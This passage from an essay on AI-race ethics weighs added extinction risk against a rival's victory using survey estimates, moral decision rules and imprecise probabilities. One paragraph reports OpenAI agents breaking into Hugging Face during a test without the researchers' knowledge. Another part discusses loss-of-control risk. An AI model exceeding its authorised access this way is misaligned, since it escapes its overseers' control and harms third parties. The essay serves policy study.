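so she thinks racing adds 7.5 points. A colleague who also says 10%, but thinks the risk would be 9.5% even with restraint, must put it at about 10.1% with a race. For him racing adds only 0.6 points. A survey that records both answers as 10% cannot distinguish them. If a third respondent thinks that restraint would let a more careless developer win, the added risk is negative.

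The table shows what share of the total danger the race itself would have to cause for each of three added risks.

| Total risk if the state races | Adds 0.1 points | Adds 1 point | Adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% of the total | All of it | Impossible |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 0.4% | 4% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

If one state's haste accounts for a tenth of the danger, it adds one percentage point of risk on the median estimate, 0.1 points on a 1% estimate, and five points on Irving's. Expert estimates of the total risk therefore vary enough to cover all three cases, even if everyone agrees on how much racing contributes.

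#### Comparisons of racing with restraint

Researchers have rarely estimated the risk both with and without a race. Williams's 70% estimate explicitly assumes no slowdown, but he is not reported to have estimated the risk with one.

In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, first under business as usual and then assuming that governments and companies adopt pragmatic mitigations. Under business as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the risks. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, including the centralisation of power and the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. This suggests that policy matters a good deal, but the count doesn't show how far each risk fell, because a drop from 11% to 9% counts the same as a drop from 40% to 2%. Adopting mitigations is also different from refusing to race, and the catastrophes in the study are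 far smaller than extinction.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare whole strategies in words instead of numbers. Their employer, MIRI, favours an international halt. The table gives their ratings for a halt, a national race for control of AI, today's light regulation, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. "Lock-in" means a harmful order that nobody can later change, such as a stable global tyranny.

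| Strategy | Loss of control | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | High | Medium |

These are two authors' judgements, but they show that the risk added by a national race depends heavily on the alternative. Every one of these dangers is worse under a race than under a halt. Compared with light regulation, a race raises the danger of war and lock-in but leaves loss of control in the same category. If an international halt isn't available, the added risk may therefore come mainly from war.

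Roussel and colleagues put the risk of losing control at 15%, a compromise between survey estimates of the total risk. They assume that a pause carries no risk, so they attribute the whole 15% to racing. A pause that only delayed the danger would avert less. By a rough calculation from their figures, if a rival is already racing, each percentage point of risk that a state adds by joining the race lowers the rival's chance of a safe victory by about ten points. To accept that trade, the state would have to count each citizen about 5.8 times as much as a foreigner. If the rival pauses, the state would have to count each citizen about 80 times as much.

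Opinions about speed give some indirect evidence. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents said a faster global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace and 29% the current one. Many researchers who take the danger seriously must therefore think that speed adds little risk or brings enough benefit to outweigh it. More recently, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys' questions differ, and neither covers what happens when one country slows down and another doesn't.

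### Three races compared

Nobody has measured the added risk, so the best test is to apply the rules to several values of it. In the earlier break-even example, racing cuts the rival's chance of victory by ten percentage points. If the rival won, each of the state's citizens would lose half the value of a life and foreigners would lose nothing, so the cut is worth 17 million lives to the citizens.

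If racing adds only 0.1 points of extinction risk, it causes 8.2 million expected deaths worldwide. The benefit is about twice that harm even when everyone counts equally, so justifying the race doesn't require partiality. Adding one point causes 82 million expected deaths, and the race is then justified only if each citizen counts at least 5.8 times as much as a foreigner. Adding five points causes 410 million, and the benefit then equals the harm only if foreigners count for nothing.

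The next table adds the verdicts of the other rules on the same three races.

| Rule | Adds 0.1 points | Adds 1 point | Adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Each citizen counts ten times | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Foreigners count for nothing | Allowed | Allowed | Breaks even |
| Tenfold weight, with a ceiling of 50 million expected foreign deaths | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
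| Constraint: two lives protected per expected death | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Constraint: 50 lives protected per expected death | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The same 50-to-one constraint, only for added risks above 0.5% | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fixed threshold: a million lives protected | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ignore added risks below 5% | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
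| Bounded value, half the maximum at a billion lives | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Choose the option least likely to end in disaster | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Accept no added chance of extinction | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Count future lives, if the rival's rule would not last | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only two rules allow the race that adds five points to extinction risk, and both have an obvious fault. The fixed threshold allows it because 17 million is more than a million, and the rule as stated never subtracts the 410 million deaths on the other side. A threshold of a million net lives forbids both this race and the one that adds one point. Kavka's principle allows the five-point race because the chance of some disaster, either extinction or the rival's victory, falls by five points. But a foreigner who would lose nothing under the rival gains nothing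 from the race and bears an added 5% risk of death.

The strictest constraint forbids even the smallest race, the 0.1-point one, which protects only 2.1 lives for each expected death. A deontologist who requires 50 lives protected for each expected death can still allow this race if she thinks a 0.1% risk is too small to engage the constraint, because ordinary weighing applies below the limit on risk.

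The rule against any added chance of extinction, which is close to Compton's position, could require racing if holding back would help a more careless rival win. The verdicts in the last row depend on the enormous number of lives that extinction would prevent. If that number is 10^14, a 0.1-percentage-point risk means an expected loss of 100 billion lives, about 6,000 times what the race protects.

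The cut-off and the bounded rule are unexpectedly permissive about racing. Both were attractive because they stop a government from breaking constraints over remote dangers, but here they also give less weight to the danger that the government itself creates. Under the bounded rule, everyone's death counts only about six times as much as the loss of 170 million lives, although it kills 48 times as many people. The cut-off lets a government ignore an added percentage point of extinction risk. Applying the cut-off to the total risk would avoid that result, since the total rises from 9.5% to 10.5% and neither figure is remote. Anyone who adopts a 5% cut-off should therefore say whether it applies to the added risk or the total.

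The rules differ most on a race that adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. The median survey answer implies a race of this size if racing causes a tenth of the danger. The disagreement here is mostly moral, because people who share every empirical estimate could still disagree about whether one citizen may count for six foreigners and whether a race that endangers people abroad breaks a constraint at all.

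Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. If racing accounted for ten percentage points of that risk, a government that gave its own citizens ten times the weight of foreigners could justify racing only if it cut the rival's chance of winning by about 66 points. This is possible only if the rival would otherwise have at least a 66% chance of winning.

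### When the inputs are ranges

The table uses a single number for each input as if it were known, but the ten-point cut in the rival's chance and the loss of half a life's value are invented. The next table instead uses ranges of two to 20 points for the cut and 0.2 to 0.8 of a life's value for each citizen's loss. It gives the smallest weight on citizens that would justify each race when the inputs are least favourable to racing, in the middle, or most favourable.

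| Added risk | Against: 2-point cut, loss of 0.2 | Middle: 10-point cut, loss of 0.5 | In favour: 20-point cut, loss of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 7.7 | 1 or less | 1 or less |
| 1 point | No weight is enough | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 points | No weight is enough | No weight is enough | 10.5 |

None of the three verdicts holds across the whole range. The race that adds 0.1 points of risk seemed justifiable without any partiality, but if racing has only a small effect on the rival, justifying it takes a partiality weight of nearly eight. If the effect is large and the rival is terrible enough, a weight of 10.5 could justify adding five points.

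The verdicts are even more sensitive to what would happen to foreigners if the rival won. If foreigners would lose about 8% of a life's value on average, the one-point race passes with everyone counted equally. If they would gain a little over 1% on average, the 0.1-point race fails. This gain could come entirely from the rival's own citizens, if there are 1.4 billion of them and each gains about 6% of a life's value. Nobody can estimate the effects of a future victory this precisely.

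If the rival's victory would deprive everyone on Earth of half the value of a life, racing protects the equivalent of 410 million lives. The three races then protect 50 lives, five lives and one life for each expected death. The smallest race just meets Cook's demanding ratio of 50 to one, and the one-point race meets a two-to-one constraint. So the verdicts change more often with what a government assumes its rival would do to the rest of the world than with how patriotic it is.

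Whether a state may race can also depend on whether it uses a survey's median or its average. If a tenth of the total risk is due to racing, racing adds 1 percentage point on the median answer of 10% and 1.8 points on the average of 18.3%. A state that weights its citizens tenfold may add up to 1.5 points in exchange for a ten-point cut, so it may race on the median but not on the average. Neither figure is obviously correct. The average is the natural choice under the expected-deaths rule if every respondent deserves equal trust, because it gives a 50% answer more influence than a 10% one. The median is safer if some of the extreme answers are careless.

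#### Deciding with imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers think that when the evidence is this poor, a person should hold a range of probabilities, known as an imprecise probability, rather than a single one. Suppose a government's evidence supports any added risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to five percentage points, racing would cut the rival's chance of winning by ten points, and the government gives each citizen ten times the weight of a foreigner. Racing is acceptable at the bottom of the range and unacceptable at the top, so the government needs a further rule to decide.

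A country could race if at least one risk estimate in the range supports racing, but this would permit almost anything, since someone can nearly always defend a low estimate. Or it could race only if every estimate supports it, which would forbid this race. The stricter rule fits a constraint well, because a constraint protects the people at risk, and those who impose a danger should have to show that it is small. Häggström argued the same way about companies that release new models.

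Advocates of racing will answer that restraint is also a gamble. Requiring unanimous support before racing ignores the possibility that the rival's victory is much more likely or much worse than expected. A cautious government could instead compare the worst estimates for each option. Racing would then add five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, or 410 million expected deaths. Restraint would raise the rival's chance of winning by 20 points, and if the rival won, each citizen would lose the equivalent of 0.8 of a life, so the expected loss to citizens would be equivalent to 54 million lives. This comparison strongly favours restraint. But if the rival would treat the whole world as badly as the state's citizens, the expected loss from restraint rises to the equivalent of 1.3 billion lives, and the comparison favours racing.

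Someone must also choose which risk estimates the range includes. If it includes every view, Soares's belief that extinction is the most likely outcome would block any race under the unanimity rule. But the rule would not protect anyone if the government could exclude any view it found alarmist. A sensible range would include the estimates that informed people still defend after hearing the objections, though one interested party would struggle to judge alone which ones qualify.

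### Who should judge that the threshold is reached

In an AI race, the government that decides whether the emergency is real would also gain from saying that it is. Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence it relies on. Most of what it knows about the rival's programme comes from its intelligence services, and most of what it knows about the danger of its own companies' AI systems comes from those companies.

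The companies may not know enough either. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. The independent groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated, but at OpenAI's invitation. Outside inquiries are a weak check on a company that can decline to invite them, and a weaker one on a government that wants good news.

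Fairly small errors can change the verdict. Suppose a race would really add two points of extinction risk and cut the rival's chance of winning by five points. To justify racing, a state would need to count each citizen about 92 times as much as a foreigner. If officials estimate half the true danger and twice the true benefit, they will believe that the race adds one point and cuts the rival's chance by ten, and the required weight falls to 5.8. Officials could make these errors without lying, just by being somewhat optimistic about their own engineers and somewhat pessimistic about their rival.

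Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect such errors. They think some American advocates of racing believe what they say about China, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, which Rendall and colleagues compare with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in rivalry overstated foreign dangers. Irving, who once worked for two of the companies, told Reuters that the companies could stop on their own and that they overestimate how far the race is purely a coordination problem.

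Critics of racing also have commitments that may affect their judgments. MIRI was campaigning for a halt when Barnett and Scher rated the strategies, and Palisade chose whom to interview. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind sensibly told viewers of those interviews to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

#### Several judges, each deciding alone

Errors matter more when several states can act separately. Suppose a race is unjustified, and each of five governments studies the question honestly but has a 20% chance of mistakenly approving it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will race is

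1 − 0.8^5 = 67%.

Rendall and colleagues mention the unilateralist's curse, a problem in which the least cautious actor determines the result for everyone. A government that is alone in thinking a race is justified should treat the others' reluctance as evidence that it is wrong. Their reluctance is weaker evidence when they have their own reasons to want it to hold back, as a rival certainly does.

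#### Sharing the judgement

The 272 experts rated AI users and the general public as most vulnerable to AI's risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with them to developers and to governments and other governing bodies. This split is normal for technical risks, but here the people responsible also want to win the AI race. Voters could restrain their own government. In an AI Policy Institute poll cited by NDTV, 65% of Americans wanted US companies to slow down even if China did not agree to. The results of such polls depend heavily on wording, and in any case Americans cannot accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries, such as Kenya.

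A better arrangement would have different judges answer different parts of the question. Independent evaluators with guaranteed access could estimate how much a programme adds to the danger. People abroad can best judge how much they would mind a rival's victory, and their answer affects the verdict more than most of the other answers. The government could still judge what its own citizens stand to lose, since it has the most right to do so.

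The usual objection is that such a process would be slow and expose secrets. Outside judges may also have their own interests, since many countries trade with both sides. If the rival were weeks from a decisive lead, a government could reasonably refuse to wait. But the United States and China have had years to prepare, and a government can do part of the work without revealing its intelligence. It can state in advance how much added risk it would accept, for what reduction in the rival's chances, and what evidence would make it stop. If it later changed those limits, it would have to explain why publicly.

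A state should also leave a margin for its own bias. If it weights its citizens tenfold and believes that racing would add one point of risk in exchange for a ten-point cut, it will conclude that it may race. But if the true cut is six points, it should not race.
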